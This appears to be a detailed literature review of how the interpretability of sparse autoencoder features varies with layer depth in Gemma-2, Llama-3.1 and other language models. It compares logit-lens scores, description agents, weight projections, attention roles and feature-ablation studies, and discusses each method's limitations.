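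Features with an output score of at least 0.1 and an input score below 0.1 had a negative PMI on average. Arad and colleagues take this as a sign of successful steering, because the model was producing the top lens token itself, and a word rarely follows itself in ordinary text. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 had a much higher PMI, whether their output score was high or low. They conclude that hybrid features may be less suitable for steering, since someone who wants text about contacts will get text about lenses.

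This test uses PMI values calculated from a standard collection of web text and excludes token pairs that have no value there, so it covers only 100 to 200 pairs per model. But the result fits the examples. When a feature represents the current word, amplifying it makes the model continue as though that word had just appeared.

This also helps explain why hybrids are rare. If a feature has a high input score, many of its activating words are on its lens list. Steering with the feature then tends to produce the words that come after those activating words, so the output score stays low unless one of these next words is also on the list. The gap between the two kinds of feature is therefore partly due to how seldom words repeat immediately, and partly due to the choice to keep 20 tokens on the list.

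### One list for two scores

Both scores depend on the same 20 tokens returned by the lens, so a feature can score well only if its role shows up in those individual tokens. A feature for a topic spread over hundreds of words could have a clear role and still score low on both. The low scores in the middle layers may therefore be partly due to how the features are scored.

Arad and colleagues consider a related objection, that the logit lens tends to give uninterpretable results in early layers. They reply that many early features have coherent lens tokens, and that input scores are already high at layers 0 and 1. For example, one layer 1 feature has lens tokens such as "cleared" and "clearance", is active on "cleared" and "clearing", and has an input score of 0.844. A layer 0 feature has lens tokens such as "inning" and "IN" and is active on the letters "in" at the end of "elastin".

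The reply shows that the lens does not return noise for these features, since noise would not match the activating text so often. But it shows only that the lens tokens describe what activates an early feature, which is less surprising in a model with tied embeddings. The near-zero output scores suggest that the tokens usually don't describe what the feature does to the output. Arad and colleagues write that these early features "promote" coherent sets of tokens, yet when they amplify a typical early feature, the model does not produce those tokens.

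Testing whether early features have describable effects, and whether late features have describable inputs, requires a measure that does not use lens tokens. Liu and colleagues provide one for the same SAEs of Gemma-2 2B. Their language-model agent, DAFI, writes one description of what activates a feature and another of what the feature does, then tests both and revises them for up to ten rounds. They applied it to 50 features from each of five layers.

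To test the input description, a model writes sentences that should activate the feature and closely related sentences that should not. To test the output description, DAFI amplifies the feature in text where it is already active, and records up to 30 tokens whose logits rise most and up to 30 whose logits fall most. A judge model decides which of these tokens fit the description. The score is

(rise in logits of tokens that fit − fall in logits of tokens that fit) / total rise in logits

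The subtraction penalises descriptions so broad that they also cover tokens the feature suppresses. The table gives the results by layer, with effect scores for both DAFI's first description and the one it finally selected.

| Layer | Activating sentences correct | Related sentences correct | Effect, first description | Effect, final description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 0.230 | 0.682 |
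| 6 | 95.2% | 92.0% | 0.313 | 0.714 |
| 12 | 94.8% | 90.0% | 0.276 | 0.664 |
| 18 | 90.4% | 90.8% | 0.338 | 0.719 |
| 24 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 0.468 | 0.697 |

At layer 24, where Arad and colleagues' typical input score is close to zero, DAFI's input descriptions were right for 94% of sentences of each kind. Late features evidently still have regular inputs. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that late features are about as easy to describe by their activating text as middle ones. The lens list does change with depth, matching the words that activate the feature in early layers but not in late ones.

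The output results are harder to interpret. The final scores are almost the same at every depth, so even features at layer 0 seem to have effects that someone can describe. One layer 0 feature is active on the name of Mswati III, the king of Swaziland, and makes words such as "Prince" and "Royal" more likely. Another is active on "progress" and makes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" more likely.

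However, DAFI uses the score as feedback and keeps revising the description until it passes or the rounds run out. It can also change the prompts and the steering strength. A high final score therefore shows that some description fits the observed changes, but not that it would predict the feature's effect in new text. The score also divides by the total rise, so a weak effect can score as high as a strong one. The first descriptions, written before any feedback, score about twice as high at layer 24 as at layer 0. Late effects therefore seem easier to put into words, but early features have more describable effects than their near-zero output scores suggest.

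Liu and colleagues also write that in shallow layers, the logit lens tokens often resemble the tokens that activate the feature, while in deep layers the lens tokens are closer to the actual effect of steering. In middle layers, according to the paper, neither the activating text nor the lens tokens reliably predict that effect. Liu and colleagues give no figures, but if they are right, this pattern would produce much the same profile as Arad and colleagues found, even if every feature had both a clear input and a clear output.

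One example feature from layer 12 is active on words about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. Its role is simple to describe, but it could easily have a low output score, even if all 20 of its lens tokens were destinations, because its effect covers many place names.

The same study makes it less clear what it means for most features to lie close to an axis. Liu and colleagues compared the two descriptions of each of the 215 features for which both had passed. In 63.7% of cases, the feature was active on one concept and promoted a different but related one. In another 7%, they could find no connection between the two concepts. Only the remaining 29.3% of features were active on and promoted the same concept.

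A list of 20 tokens cannot easily match two different concepts. If about seven in ten features have different concepts on their input and output sides, most features will score low on at least one side, whether or not they specialise in reading or writing. The percentages are rough because a language model helped to assign the categories, and two researchers who independently labelled 40 features agreed on only 70% of them. Still, a feature with one score near zero may have a role on that side, described by words that the lens did not return.

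Some evidence suggests that middle-layer features really are harder to describe. *SAEExplainer* tested written descriptions at five depths of Gemma-2 9B, and all of its scores dipped at 50% depth. Those tests do not count lens tokens, so the lens cannot fully explain the low scores in the middle layers. DAFI's final output scores are also lowest at layer 12, but only by a few hundredths. The DAFI layers nearest to the region where Arad and colleagues found both scores low are 12 and 18, which lie just outside it at 46% and 69% relative depth.

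In late layers, the results in *SAEExplainer* differ greatly from the lens-based scores. At 70% and 90% depth, its descriptions still scored above 80% on the input test. Their scores on the output test kept falling and were lowest at 90%, where Arad and colleagues found high output scores. These results can both be true because the measures are different. A late feature may reliably produce its lens tokens even when a description that fits its activating text poorly predicts those tokens.

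### Other models and other SAEs

The profile is based on one SAE family and two sizes of one model. Arad and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they examined only the residual stream, so features from attention or MLP blocks may behave differently. No published study seems to have computed both scores layer by layer for another model or SAE family.

The output score has also been used more widely on its own. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs of five designs on Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen-2.5 3B, and used the output score as one way to choose features for steering. They worked at a single middle layer of each model, so their results cannot show how the score changes with depth. Choosing features by output score improved steering in all three models, which shows that the score is useful beyond Gemma Scope. The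 typical feature at such depths in Gemma 2 has an output score near zero, but a minority of features are evidently still useful for steering.

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing the depth profile on another model, though they used their own scores. They ran DAFI on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with SAEs from a different family, Qwen-Scope. Without using what it had learned on Gemma, DAFI produced output descriptions that scored 0.446 at layer 0, 0.176 at layer 7, 0.518 at layer 14, 0.371 at layer 21 and 0.573 at layer 27. The lowest score was a quarter of the way through the model, and the second highest was halfway through. DAFI's input descriptions also did worst at layer 7, where only 54% of the sentences that should have activated a feature did so.

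These differences are uncertain with only 20 features per layer, and no sampled layer falls between 50% and 75% depth. But if the hardest layers to describe come much earlier in Qwen3 than in Gemma 2, the boundaries at 50% and 66% may be specific to Gemma. Repeating the original scoring on Llama-3.1-8B would be more informative, because its embeddings are not tied, so tying could not explain a high input score in its early layers.

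## Evidence from the model's weights and hidden states

Liu and Deng classify features without running any text through the model. They multiply the SAE's weights by the model's embedding and output matrices, which takes little enough compute to do for every feature at every layer. They study both sizes of Gemma-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and output, and Llama-3.1-8B, which uses separate ones. The comparison suggests that the input score of Arad and colleagues works in early layers only because Gemma-2 shares this matrix.

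### Two projections

For each feature, Liu and Deng compute two scores for every token in the vocabulary:

input-side scores = W_embed e

output-side scores = W_unembedᵀ LN(d)

Here e is the feature's encoder direction and d is its decoder direction. The output-side scores come from applying the logit lens to d. The input-side score of a word such as "primary" is the dot product of its embedding with e. The encoder would compute this same product if the residual stream at some position held only that embedding, so a high score means that the word alone pushes the feature towards being active.

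The input-side projection skips the layers before a feature, just as the logit lens skips the layers after it, so the projection should be least accurate in late layers. A late feature can respond to a consistent set of words and still have a meaningless input-side list if earlier layers have changed how the residual stream represents those words.

### What counts as a coherent list

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its highest-scoring tokens meet three criteria. They chose these criteria from 23 candidates because the three overlap only moderately.

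- Levenshtein similarity compares spellings. The Levenshtein distance between two tokens is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer token and subtracting the result from 1 gives the similarity, so "hair" and "hairs" score 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The criterion uses the average over all pairs among the top ten tokens.
- Cosine similarity compares the embedding vectors of the same ten tokens, again averaged over pairs. Words with related meanings can score well here even if their spellings differ.
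- Entropy measures how evenly the scores spread over the top 100 tokens, after a softmax turns them into probabilities. An entropy of H is what an even spread over e^H tokens would give, so a low value means that one or two tokens stand out.

Liu and Deng set the cut-off for each criterion at the median for one calibration layer and apply the same cut-offs at every other layer. The calibration layer is about two thirds of the way through the model for the output side and near the start for the input side. One feature that passes at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B has top tokens such as "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

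The cut-offs differ a lot between models. On the output side, the entropy cut-off corresponds to an even spread over fewer than two tokens in Gemma-2 and about 18 in Llama-3.1. The share of passing features is therefore of little use for comparing models, but its change with depth within a model is informative. The Gemma-2 criterion also tends to exclude features with broad effects, and might well exclude the tourism feature from layer 12, which promotes the names of many destinations.

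### Tied and untied models

The table gives the average share of features per layer that pass all three criteria.

| Model | Embeddings | Output side | Input side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | tied | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B | tied | 25.6% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | separate | 20.8% | 8.9% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features that pass on the input side is very high in the first layers, falls quickly and is negligible after the first third of the layers. The share that pass on the output side starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer. Around layer 11 of 32, fewer than 1% of features pass on either side.

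In Gemma-2, both projections give a U-shaped curve, with many features passing in early layers, few in the middle and many again in late layers. The curves look alike because both projections use the same matrix and a feature's encoder and decoder directions are similar in these SAEs. The U-shape alone therefore cannot show which end of the model handles input words and which handles output words. The Llama-3.1 results do separate the two, with input words early and output words late.

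Liu and Deng attribute the difference between the models to tying. That is plausible, but the SAEs also differ in size, activation function and how closely their encoder and decoder directions agree. The low point also comes earlier in Llama-3.1, about a third of the way through. DAFI's results on Qwen3 had already suggested that the position of the hardest layers to describe varies between models.

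### How reliable the classification is

Because the cut-offs are arbitrary, Liu and Deng varied them from the 25th to the 75th percentile. In Gemma-2 2B, this lowered the output-side share from 50% to 10%. The order of the layers hardly changed on the output side, where the rank correlation with the original profile stayed above 0.95 in all three models. The input side was less stable, with correlations as low as 0.72 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.79 in Llama-3.1.

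The entropy criterion may be part of the problem on the input side. The highest possible entropy over 100 tokens is log 100, or about 4.605, and the input-side cut-offs lie between 4.598 and 4.605, so a feature can pass with nearly equal scores. The entropy of such scores depends heavily on the length of the encoder vector, since a longer vector spreads the scores out without changing their order. Liu and Deng normalise the decoder direction but not the encoder direction, so some of the input-side change with depth may come from encoder length.

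They also used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge whether each feature's top five tokens expressed one coherent meaning. The sample had 1,000 features that passed all three criteria and 1,000 that failed all three, at each of eight layers per model and projection. The model's judgments matched the classification with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample left out features that passed only one or two criteria, which would have been the hardest to judge. For Llama-3.1, it included input-side lists only up to layer 10 and output-side lists only from layer 16. The check therefore confirms that the lists that pass are coherent, but not that coherent lists are missing elsewhere.

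A coherent list might be unrelated to what the feature does. To test this, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 passing features per layer. They used the text that activates each feature most, cut off at the token where the activation peaks, and recorded how far the logit of the feature's top lens token moved. As a control, they ablated a feature that failed all three criteria, was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of about the same length. The table shows the median change at some of the 16 layers.

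| Model | Layer | Passing features | Controls | Pairs where the passing feature had more effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 30 | 2.13 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 2.93 | 0.09 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

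Across all 16 layers, the passing feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. The test is less demanding than it looks, because it measures the logit of the passing feature's own top token, and there is no particular reason to expect an unrelated feature to affect that token. The two ablations may also differ in size, because Liu and Deng match the length of the vector but not the activation, and the passing feature is at its peak while the control only has to be active.

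They also measured the change in all the next-token probabilities together, which removes the first problem but not the second. The median KL divergence was between 0.02 and 0.38 for passing features and at most 0.005 for controls. So the lens list does identify features that affect the output, although the choice of controls probably exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

The result for layer 5 can be consistent with the near-zero output scores that Arad and colleagues found in early layers. A change of 1.36 in a logit multiplies or divides a token's odds by only about four, if the other logits stay the same. A token with a probability of one in a million would end up at no more than about four in a million. The low scores could also arise because many early features make the words on their lists less likely, since Liu and Deng report only the size of the change, not its direction.

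### What tying means for the input score

Arad and colleagues' input score relies on lens tokens, which come from the output matrix. An early-layer feature for "primary" can score high because Gemma-2 uses the same vector for the word as input and output.

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared each token's input and output vectors in two untied models. The average cosine similarity was 0.012 in OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so the two vectors are nearly at right angles on average. After fitting the best linear map between the matrices of input and output vectors, they found similarities of 0.57 and 0.52. The matrices therefore have related structures, but the logit lens doesn't apply such a map.

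This suggests that the same input score would be close to zero in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, even for a feature that is active on only one word, though no one seems to have published the calculation. The near absence of coherent output-side lists in early Llama-3.1 layers supports this inference. VocabProj's results on the input test fit it less well, since they were good for Gemma-2's residual features but poor for those of GPT-2 small, which also has tied embeddings.

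To check the inference, one could take early Llama-3.1 features and compare their activating tokens with three lists of top tokens:

1. the decoder direction projected through the output matrix, as in the original score
2. the decoder direction projected onto the embedding matrix
3. the encoder direction projected onto the embedding matrix

If tying is the reason, the activating tokens should appear in the second and third lists but not the first. If they appear only in the third, the more likely reason is that encoder and decoder directions differ so much in these SAEs. Training SAEs on the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B that Lopardo and colleagues used would give a cleaner comparison. The two versions share an architecture, though their training data differ somewhat.

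The finding that early Gemma-2 features track words in the text still holds, because the tokens that activate these features match their lists. But in a model with untied embeddings, a low input score in the early layers would not be evidence against the pattern, and comparisons between models should use the embedding matrix for the input side.

A readable list in an early layer also doesn't show that the model has begun to predict. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tuned lens on both OLMo-1B models. A tuned lens is a logit lens with a linear correction learned for each layer to bring its output as close as possible to the model's final prediction. At the input layer, the remaining gap was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one. So in this pair, the tied model's early layers are further from the final prediction, although the plain logit lens should return more recognisable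 words there.

### Features that act on attention

Between the two ends of the U-shape, few features have a coherent list on either side. Liu and Deng argue that features in these layers work largely through attention. An attention head computes a query and a key at every position, and each position attends most to those earlier positions whose keys best match its query. The decoder vector of an active feature is part of the stream that the next layer reads, so it contributes to both. With feature i on the query side and feature j on the key side, the contribution to the attention score in one head is

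s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head

where q_i and k_j are the two normalised decoder vectors after the head's query and key matrices, and d_head is the number of coordinates in a query. Liu and Deng then apply a softmax over all j, as though every feature in the SAE were competing for attention. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives more than 95% of this simulated attention to just ten features. In an SAE with 16,384 features, an even split would give ten features 0.06%. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of each of the ten features that attend to it most.

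On average across layers, 54% of the features in Gemma-2 9B are query specialists and 6% are key hubs, compared with 10% and 0.9% in Llama-3.1. Liu and Deng attribute part of this gap to the larger Llama-3.1 SAEs, in which each feature competes with twice as many others.

These ablations resemble the earlier ones. Removing a query specialist changed how its head distributed attention, with a median KL divergence of 0.01 to 0.25 depending on the layer, and had a larger effect than the control in 93–100% of pairs. Removing a key hub changed the attention it received from later positions by no more than about 0.003 on average, but the change still exceeded the control's in 88–98% of pairs.

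The evidence that these roles peak in the middle layers is weaker. Liu and Deng average each query feature's score over all keys, then add up the averages over heads. In Gemma-2, the total is negative in early and late layers and strongly positive in between. In Llama-3.1, it is negative almost everywhere, though its magnitude is largest in the middle layers. They explain that the sign in Llama-3.1 need not matter, because adding the same amount to all of a query's scores leaves the softmax unchanged. For the same reason, a query's average score over all keys has no effect on the softmax in either model, so a high average does not mean that the feature directs attention more strongly.

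The other results do not show a clear peak either. Specialists occur at every depth, and ablating query specialists had the largest effect at the earliest layer sampled in each model. In Gemma-2, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, matching the model's alternation between local and global attention. The safer conclusion is that many features act on attention, including in layers where token lists explain little.

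Liu and Deng name no individual specialist, but Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) describe a neuron that does a similar job in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. When neuron 3594 in layer 4 of a GPT-2 medium model is active, head 0 in layer 5 attends more to the marker at the beginning of the text. Heads generally write very little when they attend to this marker. In the median head, the output for it is 19 times smaller than the average for other tokens. Because the attention at each position must add up to 1, more attention to the marker leaves less for other tokens, so the neuron in effect reduces the head's output. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the neuron's contribution to the head's input, attention to the marker fell and the head's output grew.

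An SAE feature with this role would probably have input and output scores near zero, because neither what activates it nor its effect has to correspond to a list of words. This is another reason not to conclude from the low scores in Gemma-2's middle layers that the features there lack a function.

### Where the stream turns from the current word to the next

An SAE feature describes a part of the residual stream, so the stream itself should show a similar change with depth. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens directly to the stream at every layer of Gemma-2 2B. On 1,000 sequences from Wikipedia, they counted how often the top five tokens included the current word and how often those tokens included the next word in the text. The current word appeared more often until about layer 17 of 26, after which the next word did.

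The shift from decoding to the current word to decoding to the next one varies a good deal between words. In a passage about the Fourier transform that contains "musical chord into", the stream at "musical" still decodes to "musical" at layer 20 and changes to "instrument" only after that. At "chord", it stops decoding to the current word around layer 11, gives "itself" for several layers and reaches "into", the correct next word, at layer 18. At "into", it decodes to fragments of program code at some of the layers in between. Lys and colleagues say these intermediate layers have no meaningful correspondence to either word.

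The early part of this result is expected in a tied model. How long the word remains readable is more informative. Layer 17 is at 65% relative depth, almost exactly where the late region begins in Arad and colleagues' profile. This agreement suggests that the profile comes from the model rather than from how researchers trained the SAEs. However, both studies depend on the logit lens, so they could share its errors. Lys and colleagues also compared the residual stream with the vectors of the current and next word in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and found similar transitions at other depths.

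Researchers suspected that the remaining trace of the current word interferes with prediction, so they trained small GPT-2-style models that could learn to weaken the residual stream as it passes a layer. The models learned to do this almost entirely at one layer near the end. The models' scores rose by less than one point on each of four benchmarks, so the trace seems to do little harm.

Using a tuned lens instead, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers' readings are mostly very common tokens, which later layers replace with rarer ones that suit the context. This is compatible with the findings of Lys and colleagues, because the plain logit lens shows which token's vector the stream resembles, whereas the tuned lens gives the best guess at the final prediction that a linear correction can extract. When the stream holds little more than the current word, that guess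 will often be a common token.

### Prediction neurons and stages of inference

Researchers had seen much of this division in single neurons before anyone scored SAE features by depth. Gurnee and colleagues projected the output weights of every MLP neuron through the output matrix in five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random initializations. Some neurons, called prediction neurons, raise the logits of a small set of related tokens, such as years, and have little effect on most others. They become common after about the halfway point. Suppression neurons lower the logits of a similar set, and they greatly outnumber prediction neurons at the very end of the model.

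GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, which don't tie them, and got largely the same result. This result and the late layers of Llama-3.1 show that the output half of the pattern does not depend on tying. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons, mostly in the first two layers, that are active only on one word or word piece. They identified these neurons from activations rather than projections, so tying cannot have produced the match between neurons and input tokens.

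Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, fitted these findings into a hypothesis about the whole model. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. In the middle of a model this did surprisingly little damage, while deleting the first layer was catastrophic. From this and other measurements, including some on Microsoft's Phi models, they proposed four overlapping stages:

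1. Detokenization combines word pieces and nearby words into larger units.
2. Feature engineering builds up representations of the context, with little progress towards a prediction.
3. Prediction ensembling begins around the midpoint, where many prediction neurons jointly favour certain next tokens. Their number peaks at about 85% relative depth.
4. Residual sharpening adjusts the final probabilities, largely through suppression neurons.

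The second stage might explain why neither projection reveals much in some layers, since the features there represent neither single input tokens nor single output tokens. The first stage may help explain why the input-side projection fades in Llama-3.1. Once a model has combined the pieces of a word, a feature for the whole word need not resemble the embedding of any one piece. Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced this step in the older Llama2-7B in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. Attention carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP block combines it with the last piece's embedding. This happens at layer 1, but the fading in Llama-3.1 continues for about ten layers, so later processing must also contribute.

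The suppression neurons suggest that the measurements on SAE features could miss features that suppress tokens. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to be active just before a year, so someone who read only its activating text would probably conclude that it predicts years. The lens tokens would not correct this mistake, because they are the tokens whose logits a feature raises most, and the years would be at the bottom of that ranking. Liu and Deng, and Arad and colleagues, look only at the top. If many late SAE features mainly suppress tokens, both studies underestimate how many late features act directly on the output.

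## Evidence from removing single features

Lens tokens and weight projections only predict what a feature does to the output. Researchers can test the prediction by deleting the feature while the model is running and seeing what changes. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test at every layer of five models, using features that stand for a single word. In Gemma-2, deleting a late feature usually lowered its word's logit much more than deleting an early one did, while deleting an early feature disrupted the layers that followed more.

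### Features that stand for one word

Most features have no agreed correct description, so when a feature fails to affect the expected tokens, the description may be wrong. Cho and colleagues avoid this problem with single-token features, which they define as features active on one word and its variants, such as "follow", "follows" and "followed". The researcher then knows which token to watch and can look for a feature for the same token in another SAE.

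They find these features from decoder directions alone. For each feature, they compute the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every token's vector in the embedding matrix. The most similar token becomes the feature's target token. If c₁ and c₂ are the two highest similarities, then

gap = (c₁ − c₂) / c₁

For example, similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a gap of 0.5. Cho and colleagues keep a feature if its gap is in the top 1% for its layer and c₁ is above 0.2, unless the target is whitespace or a special token. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2 2B, this leaves 51 to 157 of the 16,384 features in each layer.

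Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so this procedure cannot distinguish a feature that is active on a word from one that predicts it. One of the paper's examples, from layer 22 of Gemma-2 2B, has the target token "al", but its Neuronpedia description is "the word et". The feature is presumably active on "et" and promotes "al", as in "et al.", which would make it output-aligned, like the one for "hair". In late layers, "single-token" may therefore describe only the decoder direction, not the text that activates the feature.

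Cho and colleagues then ablate each feature. Their first measure, necessity, is how much this lowers the target token's final logit, averaged over all positions where the feature is active in 4,096 short passages of web text. The controls are chosen at random from features in the same SAE that have a similar average activation but are not single-token features. Across seven combinations of model and SAE family, the target logit fell significantly more for single-token features than for controls in 178 of 208 layers.

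An unrelated control feature has no particular reason to affect the target token, which also limits the ablations that Liu and Deng used to check their classification. Cho and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, using controls whose decoder directions were as close as possible to the target token's embedding. Removing single-token features still lowered the target logit significantly more in eight of the nine layers tested. At layer 24 of Gemma-2 2B, the logit fell by 0.475 on average, compared with 0.035 for these controls. The ratio was much smaller at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the logit fell by 1.908 for single-token features and 1.318 for controls. Well-matched controls were scarce, so most were still less aligned with the target than the features they were compared with.

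### Late damage and early disruption

The second measure, anchoring, uses the logit lens. Cho and colleagues ablate a feature at one layer, then check at each later layer whether the lens reading for the target token changes more than it does for controls. They also add up the disruption over the later layers. The table shows their results for Gemma-2 2B with Gemma Scope.

| Effect of ablating a feature | First quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers | Ratio |
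|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in target token's final logit | −0.020 | −0.262 | 13 times more late |
| Total disruption at later layers | 29,000 | 4,000 | 7 times more early |

If the other logits stay the same, a change of −0.020 in the token's logit lowers its odds by 2%, and a change of −0.262 lowers them by 23%. With a different set of SAEs for the same model, late ablations did 30 times as much damage as early ones, and early ablations caused 16 times as much disruption as late ones. The rank correlation between depth and necessity was 0.70 for Gemma Scope, 0.97 for the other SAEs, and 0.81 for Gemma Scope on Gemma-2 9B. In the smaller Gemma-3 1B, late ablations did only three to four times as much damage as early ones, and early ablations caused four to seven times as much disruption as late ones.

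Cho and colleagues conclude that early features act mainly through the layers that follow, while late features affect the output directly. If so, early features influence the output in ways that reading the output matrix directly does not reveal, as with "primary" and "school".

The anchoring totals are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because features in early layers have more later layers in which a disruption can be counted. In a 26-layer model, a feature in the first six layers has an average of 22.5 layers after it, while one in the last six has 2.5. This ninefold difference is enough to explain the sevenfold difference in the table. Only the sixteenfold difference, with the other SAEs, clearly exceeds what we would expect from the number of layers.

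Anchoring also does not require later layers to respond to the ablation. The residual stream carries vectors forward, so deleting one at layer 3 also removes it from the stream at layers 4, 5 and 6. The lens reading for the target token can fall at all three layers even if what they add to the stream is unchanged.

### Which word the test watches

Necessity has a different limitation, in that it counts only the effect on the target token. For an early feature that is active on "primary" and has "primary" as its target, necessity is the fall in the logit of "primary" as the next word, although "primary" was unlikely to follow itself. If the ablation makes "school" much less likely, necessity does not count that effect. By contrast, a late feature that is active on "et" has the target "al", which is the word the model is about to write.

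Much of the rise with depth in Gemma-2 may therefore come from a change in which features the procedure selects, since those from early layers mostly represent the current word and those from late layers mostly predict the next one. This supports Arad and colleagues' finding that late features promote their own lens tokens, but it cannot show that early features affect the output less.

Llama-3.1-8B is a useful comparison because its input and output matrices are separate. Cho and colleagues select features by their similarity to the input embedding, so in this model their method should find few late features that only predict a word. The number of features selected falls from 328 at layer 1 to one at the last layer. The table compares the average change in the target logit in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 9B at similar relative depths.

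| Relative depth | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First layer (layer 0) | −0.182 | −0.006 |
| Second layer (layer 1) | −0.230 | −1.828 |
| About 25% | −0.009 | −0.510 |
| 50% | −0.193 | −0.988 |
| About 75% | −0.313 | −0.414 |
| About 93% | −0.616 | −0.108 |

In Llama-3.1, removing a feature does the most damage at layer 1, and the damage declines over the second half of the model. So removing late features does not always do more damage than removing early ones, at least when researchers select features by their input embedding. In Gemma-2 9B, the damage does not rise steadily with depth either. It is larger at the first two layers than at any of the next sixteen, so the curve somewhat resembles the U-shape that Liu and Deng found in the weights.

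The result at layer 1 of Llama-3.1 is probably the study's best evidence for indirect effects. Lopardo and colleagues found that a word's input and output vectors are nearly at right angles in two other models that use separate matrices for them. If the same is true of Llama-3.1, removing an input direction should hardly change the word's logit directly. But the logit fell by 1.8, which divides the word's odds by about six, so most of the effect must have come through later layers.

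The length of the deleted vector may also matter. Cho and colleagues match the activations of features and controls within each layer, but they do not adjust for the residual stream vector growing longer with depth, so a late ablation may remove a longer vector. In one comparison in Noël's *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), rarely active features had less effect than controls from an untrained SAE, but more effect once Noël divided each effect by the length of the deleted vector.

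### Effects on the rest of the output

Early features appear more influential in studies that measure the whole output instead of one target token. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) estimated the effect of every Gemma Scope feature at eight depths of Gemma-2 2B. It used attribution patching, which multiplies a feature's activation by the gradient of the change in output to approximate the effect of an intervention without running it. The score a feature needed to be in the top 2% for its layer was 20 times higher at layer 1 than at layer 23, so by this measure the most influential features are in the early layers.

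The method's scores correlated at only 0.36 with the effects of setting features to zero, so the twentyfold difference is not directly comparable with the necessity results. It is still a reason to doubt that low necessity in early layers means low influence.

Noël's ablations show more directly that early features work through later layers. After deleting a feature at one position, Noël measured the KL divergence in the next-token probabilities there and again three tokens later. The change can reach the later position only if an attention block in a later layer carries it across. With 300 features at each of four layers of Gemma-2 2B, the effect three tokens later, as a share of the effect at the original position, was

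- 38% at layer 5
- 36% at layer 12
- 8% at layer 19
- 2% at layer 24.

The result does not depend on lens tokens, because KL divergence covers every token in the vocabulary. Some decline in the share is inevitable, because only one layer remains after layer 24. But the share hardly changes between layers 5 and 12, even though the number of remaining layers falls from 20 to 13.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar division without using SAEs. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B while it processed ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers computed, but it affected the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. When they skipped a second-half layer only at earlier positions, computations at later positions barely changed.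 *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports much the same pattern in protein language models, although ESM3 partly departs from it.

Noël found that a feature's alignment with the output matrix predicted its effect better at layers 5 and 12 (correlations of about 0.36 and 0.34) than at layers 19 and 24 (about 0.03 and 0.15). This fits less well with the account that late features act directly through the output matrix, since alignment should then predict effects best in late layers. Noël does not explain the result, but tied embeddings might be the reason. With tied embeddings, an early feature aligned with the output matrix is also aligned with the input embedding and may represent the current word, which many later layers use. Repeating the test on a model with separate input and output matrices would help to settle this.

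Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, an effect known as self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews several studies of it. In some cases, backup attention heads take over when the usual ones are removed, and in others, components that normally suppress a prediction suppress it less. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore looks for components that become important only after others have been removed. An early ablation leaves more layers that can compensate, so a small change in the final logit may understate what an early feature normally contributes.

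### The same word in different SAE families

Cho and colleagues also found that recovery differs greatly between SAE families. They measured recovery as the share of features whose target token stays within twice its former rank in the logit lens after ablation, with some allowance for tokens near the top. Recovery was 96–98% for Llama Scope, but only 62–71% for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma-2 models. They conclude that Llama Scope features are locally redundant, meaning that other features can stand in for them.

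However, they read the rank at the same layer as the ablation, before any later layer can respond. A high score shows only that the token's rank did not depend on the deleted vector. In Llama-3.1, we should expect this for a feature that points along a word's input embedding, because the logit lens uses the output matrix, which is separate from the input embedding matrix. Deleting such a feature may hardly change the token's rank, whether or not another feature represents the same word.

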